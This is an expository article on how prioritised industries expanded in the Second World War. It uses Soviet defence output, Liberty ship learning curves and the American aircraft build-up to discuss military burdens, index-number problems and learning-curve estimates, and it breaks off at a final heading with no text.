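# Wartime production surges in the Second World War and how fast a prioritised industry can grow

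## How one industry can multiply while the economy barely grows

In the Second World War the main belligerents multiplied their output of aircraft, ships and weapons within two to four years, while their economies as a whole grew far more slowly or shrank. The economic historian Mark Harrison (1998) estimates in *The Soviet Union* that between 1940 and 1942 the Soviet defence industry's output more than trebled, from 10.5 to 38.7 billion rubles at 1937 prices, while national output fell by a third. The American economy nearly doubled in size between 1938 and 1944, but American munitions output (weapons, ammunition, military vehicles, combat aircraft and warships) grew many times faster.

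A prioritised sector is an industry that a government or large investors supply with labour, materials and money before other industries. How far it can grow depends a good deal on how small it was at the start and how much the rest of the economy can give up.

### Output, prices and the military burden

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. It includes tanks as well as tractors. Older sources often give gross national product (GNP) instead, which differs only by income that crosses borders.

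Statisticians can value this output at current prices, those of the year it was produced, or at constant prices, those of a fixed base year. At constant prices, the total changes only when quantities do. The price index used to convert current-price values into constant-price values is called the deflator. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, gives an example in its handbook, *Estimating Methods* (2023). If the index is 100 in the base year and 112 in the year of the spending, $14 of spending is worth $12.50 at base-year prices.

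The military burden is military spending as a percentage of national income or GDP. The world's burden was 2.5% in 2025, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks such spending. Wartime burdens were far higher. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, puts the US burden at 1% in 1939 and 42% in 1943, and Germany's at 70% in 1943, all at current prices. The burden covers far more than arms production, since armies also need pay, food, fuel and clothing. In 1942 the Soviet burden was 61% of GNP, but the defence industry produced only about 23% of GNP.

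A country can also use more than it makes. At first Britain had to pay for American goods in dollars, which it could earn only by exporting, while it needed its factories for rearmament. Harrison (2019), in *World War II*, notes that this constraint was removed by Lend-Lease, the American programme that supplied allies with goods without immediate payment from March 1941. By the end of the war the aid came to over $49 billion, for nearly forty nations, according to the Library of Congress' *The Lend-Lease Act*. Because of such imports, the military burden can overstate how much the domestic economy carried. The Soviet burden was again 61% of GNP in 1943, but net imports were equal to 10% of GNP, so if all of them went to the war effort, the domestic economy carried 51%.

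### Weighting growth by size

Total growth is the sum of each sector's growth, weighted by the sector's share of output at the start:

growth of the total = (share₁ × growth₁) + (share₂ × growth₂) + …

An industry's contribution to GDP growth is its own growth rate multiplied by its share of output. A sector that makes up 1% of output and doubles in a year therefore adds only one percentage point. Soviet defence industry was about 4% of national output in 1940, so its surge added only some 11 percentage points to the growth of total output over two years. The larger armed forces added about 4 more, while the collapse of farming and the rest of the civilian economy subtracted 49.

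But the sector's weight rises as it grows, so repeated doubling soon stops being negligible. The table follows an invented sector that starts at 1 unit in an economy of 100. The third and fourth columns are calculated on the assumption that the sector uses entirely new resources and the rest of the economy stays at 99 units. The last column assumes that total output never rises, so every extra unit comes out of something else.

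| Doublings so far | Sector's output | Total, if the rest stays at 99 | Growth of that total | What is left for the rest, if the total stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | – | 99 |
| 1 | 2 | 101 | 1.0% | 98 |
| 2 | 4 | 103 | 2.0% | 96 |
| 3 | 8 | 107 | 3.9% | 92 |
| 4 | 16 | 115 | 7.5% | 84 |
| 5 | 32 | 131 | 13.9% | 68 |
| 6 | 64 | 163 | 24.4% | 36 |

In the last column, the first three doublings together take 7 of everyone else's 99 units, a loss the population might hardly notice. The sixth doubling takes 32 units, nearly half of what remained. A seventh would bring the industry to 128 units, more than the 100 that the whole economy produces.

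### Where a sector's growth can come from

A sector's output can be split into three factors:

sector output = total output × the sector's share of workers × its relative productivity

Relative productivity is output per worker in the sector divided by the average for the whole economy. The equation is true by definition, so it explains nothing by itself, but it helps sort explanations by the term they affect. Total output can rise because a country puts unemployed people and idle plant to work. The share can rise when existing factories and their workers convert from civilian goods to the prioritised product. Relative productivity can rise because long runs of one design save labour.

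Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each make one unit, and 4 of them make weapons. The state moves 8 more workers into the weapons plants, and output per worker there triples. Weapons output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36 units. Total output is now 124, because the 88 remaining civilian workers still make 88. The ninefold rise is the product of 1.24 from the larger total, 3 from the larger share of workers, and 2.42 from relative productivity. The last figure is below 3 because relative productivity is measured against the economy's average, which the improved weapons plants have raised. The three factors are therefore not independent, so splitting a real surge into these parts is also somewhat ambiguous.

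A share shift, which is growth that comes from taking a larger part of total output, is the factor with a hard ceiling. If total output is constant and productivity is the same everywhere, a sector whose share rises from 1% to 45% increases its output 45-fold. These figures are hypothetical but within historical range. At constant prices, the American military burden rose from 1% in 1939 to 45% in 1944, though the economy was also growing. From 45%, even moving every worker in the country into the sector would raise its output only by a further factor of 2.2, and the state could not move them all because some were needed to grow food.

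A sector that grows only by taking a larger share of the economy can multiply at most by the highest share the country can devote to it divided by its starting share. If the limit is 50%, a sector that starts at 1% can grow 50-fold, one that starts at 5% can grow tenfold, and one that starts at 20% can grow 2.5 times. This is partly why small industries can grow by the largest multiples.

The ceiling also makes it risky to project a surge forward. An industry that went from 1% to 45% of output in four years would have an average annual multiplier (output in one year divided by output in the year before) of 2.6x. A fifth year at that pace would take 117% of everything the country makes. Once its share reaches the ceiling, the industry can grow only as fast as the other two factors allow.

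### The Baumol effect, and why war suspended it

In peacetime, a sector's share of the economy often falls when the sector does well. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) explains why with a model of two sectors that pay the same wage. In one, output per worker never changes; a horn quintet always needs five players for the same number of minutes. In the other, output per worker grows steadily, so its product becomes cheaper relative to the other's. If people keep consuming the two products in fixed proportions, the improving sector needs a smaller and smaller share of workers, and labour moves to the stagnant sector. Suppose the workforce is equally split at first and productivity in the improving sector rises by 5% a year. By Baumol's formula, the whole economy then grows by 2.5% a year at first and by about 0.4% after fifty years, when fewer than 8% of workers remain in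 the improving sector. Under this process, known as the Baumol effect, the improving sector adds less and less to GDP growth as its product gets cheaper and its weight in the economy shrinks. *Baumol's Diseases* (Nordhaus, 2006) found this pattern in American industry data for 1948 to 2001. Stagnant industries had rising relative prices, and their growing share tended to lower overall productivity growth.

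Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, and the direction of the effect depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. If a price halves, the sector's revenue stays the same when people buy twice as much and doubles when they buy four times as much. Coey (2025), writing about whether artificial intelligence would raise measured growth, argues that an economy can approach zero growth because one product has become so abundant that spending on it is negligible, even though people may be far richer. That seems right, and it means that a flat GDP figure doesn't prove that little has changed.

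Wartime governments ordered as many weapons as the factories could make and kept ordering as weapons became cheaper, while taxes and rationing stopped households from competing for the labour and steel. By 1943 Soviet weapon prices had fallen by almost 40% from their 1940 level. Under Baumol's assumptions, that saving would have released workers to civilian jobs. Instead, the Soviet government bought more weapons, and its defence budget more than doubled over the same years, from 57 to 125 billion rubles at current prices. To repeat this pattern, a private industry needs customers or investors whose demand grows faster than its prices fall, and nobody can compel them to spend.

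### Which year's prices

Falling weapon prices cause a further difficulty, this time for the measurements themselves. To add tanks to loaves a statistician has to weight them by price, and the answer depends on which year's prices supply the weights. This is the index-number problem. It is worst when the fastest-growing goods are also the ones that become cheaper, which is exactly what happens when mass production takes hold. An invented economy with two goods shows how large the effect can be:

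| | Quantity, year 1 | Quantity, year 2 | Price, year 1 | Price, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 10 | 40 | $10 | $5 |
| Food | 90 | 60 | $10 | $20 |

At year 1 prices, output is worth $1,000 in both years, so total growth is zero, and weapons rise from 10% of output to 40%. At year 2 prices, the same quantities are worth $1,850 in year 1 and $1,400 in year 2, so output falls by 24%, and weapons reach only 14% of it. Both calculations are correct. Weapons output quadruples and food output falls by a third in each, but the two calculations use different prices for weapons relative to food.

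Measuring output at the earlier year's prices generally shows higher growth than using the later year's. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, and it is one reason why official Soviet statistics, which used 1926/27 prices long after machinery had become cheap, showed such rapid growth. In the BEA handbook's example of a basket of apples and oranges, growth is 20% at the first year's prices and 6% at the second year's.

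Statisticians now deal with this by computing growth between neighbouring years both ways, taking the geometric mean (the square root of the product), and linking the results into a chain. For the invented economy above, this gives a fall of 13%. BEA has used the method for its headline figures since 1996, partly because recent prices distort measures of the distant past. According to its handbook, the prices of defence equipment in the 2000s are no guide to real defence spending in the 1940s. The parts of a chained total do not add up to it, so they cannot give accurate shares. A historian who wants to know how much of an economy went to war must still choose between current prices and those of one fixed year.

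The choice between current and prewar prices makes a large difference for the Soviet Union. A wartime official comparison put defence at 19% of net material product (national output without most services) in 1940. For 1942 it gave 38% at current prices and 57% at prewar prices. By then weapon prices had fallen by a third, and food on the farmers' free markets cost more than five times as much as in 1940. Harrison treats both figures as meaningful. The 57% figure is closer to the change in physical quantities, while the 38% figure reflects how expensive it had become to keep civilians alive, which limited what the state could divert. The choice makes little difference for the United States and Germany, because the relative prices of military and civilian goods changed much less there.

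The surest way to measure an industry's growth without price weights is to count its products. This works when the industry makes thousands of nearly identical ones, as American shipyards did with cargo ships of a single design.

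## American cargo ships: new yards, one design and falling labour per ship

That design was the Liberty ship, a freighter 441 feet long that carried 10,800 tons at about 10.5 knots. It was originally British. In September 1940, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*, British shipbuilders came to the United States with plans and the authority to order sixty freighters to replace some of those German submarines were sinking. In June 1941 the Maritime Commission, the federal agency responsible for merchant shipbuilding, authorised more than 300 ships of an adapted version for the United States. By the end of 1944 American yards had delivered 2,502.

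The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards* (1945) has the fullest contemporary figures. It measures merchant ships in dead-weight tons, the weight a ship can carry. Liberty ships made up about three-fifths of the tonnage in the table below.

| Year | Merchant ships delivered (million dead-weight tons) | Annual multiplier | Average employment in all shipyards, naval yards included (million) |
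|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 8.1 | – | 1.00 |
| 1943 | 19.3 | 2.4x | 1.66 |
| 1944 | 16.4 | 0.85x | 1.57 |

Rapid growth lasted only fifteen months. Yards delivered 198,000 tons in January 1942 and eight times as much, 1.6 million tons, in April 1943. Monthly deliveries then stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 million tons until December 1943, when they jumped to 2.06 million, the wartime peak.

Between 1942 and 1943, tonnage rose 2.4-fold and the workforce 1.65-fold, so tonnage per worker rose about 1.4-fold. These figures give only a rough measure of productivity, because many of the workers built or repaired warships and some of the labour of 1942 went into ships that the yards delivered in 1943. Still, more of that year's growth seems to have come from hiring than from higher output per worker.

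### New yards and new workers

Most Liberty ships came from yards that did not exist in 1940. The British government paid for the first two yards, and the American government paid for most of the later ones. Builders laid out one of the British yards on frozen marshland at South Portland, Maine, in the middle of the winter of 1941. They laid the first keels six months later and launched two ships by 20 December, according to a wartime report in Time. The other British yard, at Richmond in California, delivered its first ship ten months after signing its contract. The United States therefore had working yards, and people who had built ships in them, when it entered the war. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Workhorse of the Fleet* says that war production generally was small before Pearl Harbor, but that the plant and experience from those months made the later expansion much quicker.

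American shipyards of all kinds employed 168,000 people in June 1940 and 1.72 million in December 1943. On the Pacific coast, employment rose from 18,400 in January 1940 to 592,900 in July 1943, so the great majority of workers there had never worked in a shipyard before. Some managers hadn't either. Henry Kaiser, whose companies ran several of the largest yards, had become known for building dams.

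Early official forecasts of shipyard employment were far too low. *Ships for Freedom*, a federal booklet from 1941, cites an estimate from the start of that year that the yards would need 530,000 workers by September 1942. The yards employed more than that before the end of 1941, and by September 1942 they had 1.22 million workers.

Beginners could do the work because the ship's design and the way the yards were organised made it simpler. Gibbs & Cox, a New York firm of naval architects, designed the ship, wrote its specifications and often ordered the materials, according to Time's *U.S. At War*. Kaiser set up his yards as assembly plants for components from other factories and ran training schools on site, as Maritime Reporter (2014) describes. Welding replaced most of the riveting, which required workers to punch, drill and ream thousands of holes and line up the plates very exactly.

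The other large change was prefabrication. In an older yard, workers put a ship together piece by piece on the slipway, the sloping berth from which it is launched. The best Liberty yards stood on waste land with enough room for fabricating shops and assembly areas next to the slipways. Their cranes could lift 80 tons, compared with the more usual 20, so workers could finish an entire deck house on the ground before anyone laid the keel.

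### How fast labour and building time fell

The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected records for 2,404 Liberty ships from sixteen yards. The first ten ships at each yard took an average of 1.31 million man-hours each. At the nine yards that had built at least 100 ships, the average fell from 1.07 million man-hours per ship for the first ten to 540,000 for the tenth group of ten. Four yards built a thirtieth group, which averaged 384,000 man-hours per ship. Labour for individual Liberty ships ranged from 219,000 to 3.16 million man-hours.

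Building time fell even more steeply than labour per ship, which halved. In the nine largest yards, the first group of ten ships took 205 days each from keel-laying to delivery, and the tenth group took 51. Prefabrication largely explains why time fell faster than labour, since work that crews do before laying the keel adds hours but no days. For the same reason, the famous records are less impressive than they sound. One of Kaiser's Richmond yards launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel, but that count leaves out everything workers had assembled beforehand. In ordinary production, the shorter time on the slipway was very valuable because yards could build more ships a year without adding berths.

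The man-hour figures cover only work in the shipyard. Where a yard bought ready-made components, the labour that went into them was presumably counted at another factory. The figures also leave out the cost of cranes, shops and steel. Maritime Reporter reports that Kaiser's changes cut man-hours by a third but the cost of a ship by only about 15%, from $2 million to under $1.7 million.

### The learning curve

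Costs that fall as a factory accumulates output follow what economists call a learning curve. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed the usual formula in 1936:

unit cost = a × N^(−b)

N is the number of units made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and the exponent *b* sets how quickly cost falls. Each doubling of N multiplies cost by 2^(−b). If each doubling cuts labour by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. If the first ship took 1,000,000 hours, the second would take 800,000, the fourth 640,000, the eighth 512,000 and the 128th about 210,000.

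Each further doubling of a yard's total output takes twice as many ships as the last. A yard that builds ten ships a month gets from its 10th to its 20th in one month, but takes sixteen months to get from its 160th to its 320th. So even if the formula holds perfectly, labour per ship falls very fast at the start of a programme and slowly later on.

The table compares the 20% rule with two yards from the official records, which identify yards only by letter. Each figure is the average man-hours per ship, in thousands, for the ten ships ending at that number. The rule's figures start from yard B's average for its first ten ships.

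| Ships delivered | 20% less per doubling | Yard B | Yard A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,009 | 1,009 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 807 | 809 | 818 |
| 40 | 646 | 635 | 692 |
| 80 | 517 | 571 | 625 |
| 160 | 413 | 319 | 549 |
| 320 | 331 | 296 | 496 |

Labour per ship in yard B stayed close to the rule's prediction for the first forty ships and ended slightly below it. In between, it fell unevenly, dropping by 39% between the tenth and fourteenth groups of ten ships, where the rule predicts about 10%. A drop that sudden seems more likely to come from new equipment or a new method than from practice. Yard A started with almost the same labour per ship and built more ships, but its hours per ship fell by only about 14% with each doubling of cumulative output, compared with 22% in yard B.

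Some of the learning was practical knowledge from the shop floor. From August 1942 the Maritime Commission paid shipyard workers for useful suggestions, usually $25 to $100 each. One worker proposed a die with two cutting edges, so that a machine could cut a pipe and bevel its ends in one operation, which saved 432 man-hours per hull. By the end of 1944 the scheme had paid $143,000 in awards and produced over 3,000 suggestions. These saved an estimated 31 million man-hours, enough to build about fifty Liberty ships at the average man-hours per ship.

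### Practice, machinery or lower quality?

Searle (1945) published monthly labour figures for Liberty ships and four other types, and most later work relies on them. He found that the speed of improvement varied more between yards than between ship types within a yard. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, interpret this as a sign that management mattered. The gap between yards A and B fits that interpretation, but differences in sites and cranes would also produce a gap.

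Rapping (1965), in *Learning and World War II Production Functions*, examined why labour per ship had fallen so far. In Searle's data, the man-hours needed to build a Liberty ship fell from an index of 100 in December 1941 to 45 in December 1944, so output per man-hour rose by 122%. This was about 30% a year compounded, compared with a long-run rate of 2.4% for the American economy. Rapping attributed the increase largely to learning by workers and organisations. He thought the yards were an ideal place to look for such learning because the product and methods were new, and both the labour force and many of the managers had come from outside shipbuilding.

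This explanation leaves out other changes in the yards while their workers were learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) examined historical records from Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme. He found that the rise in output per worker there was strongly associated with an increase in capital per worker and a decline in ship quality. In the version published in 2001, he concluded that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the improvement in labour productivity came from the larger capital stock.

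Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Cracks were more dangerous in welded ships because they could spread from one plate to the next, whereas in a riveted hull a crack tends to stop at the plate's edge. The steel of the time also became brittle in very cold water. A congressional subcommittee reported in June 1944 that structural failure had destroyed 5 of 2,570 Liberty ships, or about one in 500. Thompson's measure covers more than these losses, because more ships cracked than sank. Even so, the decline in quality can hardly have offset much of the gain from cutting labour by more than half. The finding about capital weakens the learning explanation more, because a yard has to spend money on cranes and workshops and cannot get them through practice.

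Learning may still have played a part, because the yards gained capital and experience in the same months, which makes their effects hard to separate. Thompson later examined whether the yards also lost skills, as one would expect with such high worker turnover. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), he estimated that they lost much less than others had reported, and perhaps nothing. If he is right, much of what the yards had learned was built into their layout, tools and procedures, so it did not leave with the workers.

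### Experience and the passage of time

Lafond and colleagues studied far more products to separate two causes of falling costs. One is experience, measured by cumulative output of the product. The other is everything that improves with time however much a factory makes, such as better materials or methods from other industries. They collected 152 monthly series of labour per unit, mostly for aircraft but also for ships and Ford's military vehicles. They also collected early and late unit costs for 523 military products and price indices for the contracts of ten army departments and services.

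The effects of cumulative output and of time on cost are hard to separate in peacetime data, for two reasons. First, lower prices attract more buyers, so falling costs can raise output, whereas the learning curve assumes that rising output lowers costs. Second, output of a successful product often grows at a fairly steady percentage rate. The logarithm of its cumulative output then rises in nearly a straight line over time, and no statistical method can reliably distinguish its effect on cost from that of time.

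During the war, the armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and price had little influence on the total. When the War Production Board revised its criteria for placing contracts in March 1942, it put speed of delivery first and left price off the list. Output also stopped moving in step with time, because it rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, while the labour needed for each car continued to fall. The learning curve would predict the fall in labour, since cumulative output was still rising, but other things that improve with time could also explain it.

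To weigh the two causes, Lafond and colleagues added a time trend to Wright's formula:

unit cost = a × N^(−b) × e^(−gt)

Here *t* is time in months and *g* is the monthly rate at which cost falls regardless of output. With experience as the only explanation, one version of the model gave the familiar 20% fall in labour per doubling. In the preferred version, which compares month-to-month changes and includes the time trend, each doubling cut labour by about 14%, and labour fell another 2.2% a month regardless of output. Labour per unit fell by some 6.6% a month on average, so time accounted for a third of the decline and experience for the rest. Time's share was 60% for the unit costs and 54% for the contract prices. The published article, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), describes the contributions of experience and time as "roughly similar proportions".

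Unit costs and contract prices fell by only about 0.8% a month, an eighth of the rate for labour per unit. In these data, a doubling of cumulative output reduced unit costs by roughly 4% and contract prices by 7%. Labour fell faster partly because the labour series cover mainly aircraft, and aircraft plants improved unusually fast. New machinery may also explain part of the difference, because it lowers labour per unit by more than it lowers the full cost. The 20% rule describes labour in shipyards and aircraft plants rather well, but it is a poor guide to how much costs fall across weapons production as a whole.

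The method cannot identify why experience helped, because cumulative output stands in for anything that grows along with it, including practice, research and the kind of investment Thompson found at Calship. The study lacked monthly figures for research spending on each product. It also relied on estimates of how much of each product the country had made before the war, and under other plausible assumptions the share due to time goes as high as 70%. The effect was not universal. The prices of the army's clothing and other everyday supplies rose during the war, and the main price estimates leave that series out. Among the remaining price series, the effect of experience disappears if each is allowed its own time trend, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect.

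Some plants learned rapidly while manufacturing as a whole became less efficient. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* estimates that total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. Even among aircraft plants, Ilzetzki (2023) found in *Learning by Necessity* that productivity gains came mainly where capacity was tight.

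### Steel plate and the change of design

Shipyards learned to build Liberty ships with less labour, but each ship needed as much steel at the end of the programme as at the beginning. A hull took 3,425 tons, of which 2,725 were plate, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*. At that rate the 2,502 ships delivered by the end of 1944 used about 6.8 million tons of plate. Warships and tanks needed plate too, so officials had to ration it. In the spring of 1942 the Maritime Commission was confident that its yards could build some 16 million tons of shipping in 1943, and the main doubt was whether there would be enough steel. Deliveries fell from 1.02 million tons in September 1942 to 0.89 million in November while the shipyard workforce grew by 10%, which fits a shortage of materials better than a shortage of workers. After more steel reached the yards, they beat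 the 1943 target by about a fifth.

The decline in 1944 came instead from a change in the kinds of ships being built. As the submarine threat receded, the Maritime Commission began to replace the Liberty with the Victory ship, which carried about the same load at 17 knots, and had yards build or convert more ships for military use. Both kinds of ship weighed more relative to the cargo they could carry. The total weight of the ships delivered was slightly higher in 1944 than in 1943, although the workforce shrank by 268,000 between December 1943 and December 1944.

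Changing the design delayed production because some yards had to rebuild slipways and lay off workers until the new work was ready. Yards kept more of what they had learned when the new ship closely resembled the old one. The Victory version closest to the Liberty needed an average of 668,000 man-hours per ship for its first sixteen, fewer than the average for the first 769 Liberty ships. The version fitted out to carry troops took 1.53 million.

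## American aircraft: from a small industry to mass production

American aircraft makers had to multiply their output while combat kept changing what the armed forces wanted, a problem the Liberty shipyards largely avoided. The industry built fewer than 4,000 planes in 1938, including civil ones, and delivered more than 95,000 to the armed forces in 1944. Aircraft manufacturing had by then become the country's largest industry, and Ilzetzki puts peak spending on aircraft at a tenth of prewar GDP.

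The table uses the Army Air Forces' statistics, *Aircraft and Equipment*, which count planes when the services accepted them from the factory. Combat aircraft here are bombers, fighters and reconnaissance planes. Most other planes were trainers and transports.

| Year | All military aircraft | Annual multiplier | Combat aircraft | Annual multiplier | Heavy and very heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
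| 1940 | 6,028 | – | 3,006 | – | 61 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2x | 9,267 | 3.1x | 319 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5x | 24,882 | 2.7x | 2,618 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8x | 54,101 | 2.2x | 9,616 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1x | 74,164 | 1.4x | 16,334 |

Harrison gives almost the same numbers of combat aircraft for 1942 to 1944 (24,900, 54,100 and 74,100). His entry for 1941 covers only December, so a growth rate for 1942 calculated from his table will be far too high.

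In percentage terms, output grew fastest before the United States entered the war. Factories delivered 255 planes in January 1940 and 2,464 in December 1941, nearly ten times as many. Deliveries then rose 3.7-fold to their peak of 9,086 in March 1944. By December 1944 they had fallen to 6,585, largely because the services wanted fewer planes. Combat losses had been lower than planners expected, and officials cut the production schedule every quarter that year.

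A count of planes understates the growth because later planes were much heavier. Trainers made up 48% of deliveries in 1941 and 8% in 1944, while the share of heavy and very heavy bombers rose from under 2% to 17%. In Ilzetzki's records of airframe plants, hours worked and floor space both grew about 2.5-fold from January 1942, while the number of planes grew 3.5-fold, which suggests that total factor productivity rose about 35%. If output is measured by airframe weight instead, productivity rose roughly 250%, which implies that the weight of monthly output grew eight- or ninefold. Weight probably overstates the gain, since a large airframe usually takes fewer hours per pound than a small one.

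### Foreign orders and government factories

British and French orders started the expansion. Between the spring of 1938 and September 1939 the two countries ordered more than 1,500 American planes, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. Their orders grew after Congress lifted an arms embargo in November 1939, and Britain took over the French contracts when France fell. By the autumn of 1940 Britain planned to buy more than 14,000 planes, over twice as many as American factories delivered to all military customers that year.

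The two governments also paid for buildings and machinery. By February 1941 they had committed $123 million to extending plants and speeding up production, and their orders had roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines. According to the official history, this money may have brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year.

Floor space in airframe, engine and propeller plants rose from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 13.1 million a year later and 25.5 million at the start of 1941. It nearly doubled during 1940, and deliveries more than tripled in 1941. Longer working hours probably explain part of the faster growth in deliveries, because before the expansion most aircraft plants ran little more than one shift a day.

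American orders began more slowly. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, but in June Congress lowered the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They also feared that a short emergency would leave them with factories nobody needed. They said the tax rules would make them write off a new plant over sixteen to twenty years, and they asked for five. Seven weeks after Congress had voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them. In October, Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and allowed the faster write-off.

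Many companies and banks still would not take the remaining risk, so the government took it. Under one arrangement, a firm borrowed the money for a plant and the government repaid the full cost in five yearly instalments. More often, the government built the factory at its own expense and had a private company run it. It usually did so through the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the federal Reconstruction Finance Corporation. The government paid almost 90% of the total cost of expanding the industry and converting other factories to aircraft work.

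According to the official history, the new capacity was virtually complete before the country had been at war for a year. Output peaked more than a year later. Construction was relatively quick. Ilzetzki finds that spending on structures best predicts the floor space a plant was using about nine months later. Once a building was up, managers still had to install tools, find workers and get thousands of parts to arrive in the right order.

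### Car makers and Willow Run

Car makers knew more about mass production than anyone else, but the aircraft companies did not want them as competitors. The Air Corps had proposed to give car firms educational orders, small contracts that let a company practise making an unfamiliar weapon, but the War Department respected the aircraft industry's objections until 1940. It was 1941 before the Air Corps received $11 million for such orders with Ford, Chrysler and Hudson, to prepare them to make heavy bombers.

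Ford's part was to build the B-24, a four-engined bomber that Consolidated had designed and was building in San Diego. Sorensen, a Ford executive, visited the San Diego factory and saw a plane "put together as a tailor would cut and fit a suit of clothes". Ford set out to build the B-24 on an assembly line at Willow Run in Michigan. The table compares the two plants' B-24 deliveries.

| Plant | 1940–41 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | January–August 1945 | Total |
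|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated, San Diego | 176 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 | 631 | 6,725 |
| Ford, Willow Run | 0 | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 | 1,486 | 6,792 |

In 1942 Willow Run delivered one bomber for every 47 from San Diego. By the end of 1943 its total deliveries were still little more than a third of San Diego's. In 1944 it averaged 333 a month, 63% more than San Diego, and supplied about a quarter of the country's heavy bombers. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, no single plant had ever produced a greater weight of airframes in a year. But Willow Run reached full output just as the need for heavy bombers was levelling off. Four-fifths of its bombers came after the end of 1943, and national deliveries of heavy bombers peaked in March 1944.

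Keeping workers was one of Willow Run's difficulties. Its monthly quit rate went as high as 50%, compared with about 4% in aircraft plants generally, according to a history that Ilzetzki cites.

Ford's slow start seems to have come mostly from the difficulty of starting a new plant on a combat aircraft, rather than from its inexperience with aircraft. Republic, an established aircraft firm, had a similar record at its new fighter plant in Evansville, Indiana, which built 10 planes in 1942, 1,131 in 1943 and 3,087 in 1944. General Motors' two aircraft plants in New Jersey delivered 26, 2,546 and 6,611 in the same years. North American's new plant in Dallas reached high output much sooner, with 711 planes in 1941 and 3,697 in 1942, but these were all single-engined trainers, which are simpler to build.

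The plant-by-plant deliveries in *Aircraft and Equipment* show how much of the surge came from the existing industry. The first row of the next table includes every plant that delivered at least one military plane in 1940.

| Plants delivering aircraft in 1944 | Planes in 1944 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that had delivered military planes in 1940 | 52,000 | 55% |
| Plants of Ford, General Motors and Nash-Kelvinator | 10,600 | 11% |
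| All other plants | 32,600 | 34% |

The plants in the first row increased their deliveries 8.6-fold. Most planes in the last row came from new branches that established aircraft companies opened in places such as Dallas, Oklahoma City and Long Beach. Most of the finished planes therefore came from the existing industry as it expanded at old and new sites, and about a ninth came from car makers.

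This count understates the car makers' contribution, because Ford's planes were far heavier than average and the car industry also made parts for planes that other companies assembled. The Aerospace Industries Association gives a substantial share of the credit to firms with little or no experience of aviation, which is more plausible for parts than for finished aircraft. Many of the plants in the first row had grown enormously, often at the government's expense, so the row does not show that the old buildings could have produced so much. Willow Run was also a new factory, so Ford brought mainly managers and methods from the car business.

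### Subcontractors, beginners and frozen designs

Before the war, aircraft companies had assembled nearly the whole plane under one roof. They disliked subcontracting because it made schedules harder to keep, but after Pearl Harbor they had little choice. For the median airframe plant, the share of assembly hours worked in outside feeder plants rose from about 10% to 30%. The main factory trucked parts to a workshop in a small town, where workers assembled a wing tip, for example, and sent it back. This let companies employ people who lived too far from the main plant to commute.

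How easily a plant could find workers depended on where it was. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, counts five million Americans still unemployed at the end of 1941, and notes that Germany had put its unemployed to work on arms and infrastructure long before. Ilzetzki, by contrast, describes the American economy as close to full employment by then. In Seattle, Boeing was desperately short of workers. From February 1942, new hires at its main bomber plant only replaced those who left, and the number of production workers stayed around 17,000.

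The Seattle plant delivered 1,259 B-17 bombers in 1942 and 2,837 in 1944. Feeder plants helped, though they never did more than a third of the work. The workforce was becoming less skilled, because the craftsmen who had built the early B-17s enlisted or became supervisors, and many of their replacements held factory jobs for only a year or two. Kazuhiro Mishina, whose study of the plant Ilzetzki draws on, therefore rejects the idea that output rose because individual workers gained experience. Managers divided the airframe into many more sections so that more people could work on one plane without getting in each other's way. They also abolished the central parts store and kept only eight to ten days' supplies in small bins.

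Other companies reduced what a beginner had to know. Douglas replaced ordinary blueprints with three-dimensional cutaway drawings, which workers could follow without much technical training, and the rest of the industry copied them. At North American's Kansas City bomber plant, a new manager split the plane's five main sections into assemblies, sub-assemblies and individual parts. Output per hour there nearly tripled between early 1943 and mid-1945. Capital per worker almost doubled over the same period, so the gain did not come from the new arrangement alone.

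An assembly line works best when the product never changes, but pilots kept discovering what their planes lacked. Officials therefore froze designs at the factory and moved the changes elsewhere. The Army Air Forces and the War Production Board agreed to buy standard models, and separate modification centres adapted the finished planes for particular uses and repaired factory faults. This kept the lines moving, but a plane could leave the factory before it was ready for combat.

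The use of modification centres also meant that some labour was no longer counted at the factory. If plants had only appeared more productive because they left work unfinished, employment at the centres should have risen along with factory productivity. Ilzetzki checked this for the few centres that served only one plant and found almost no relation between the two. Employment at a centre did rise nearly in step with total hours at its plant, so modification still added to the labour each plane required.

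### Did the orders themselves raise productivity?

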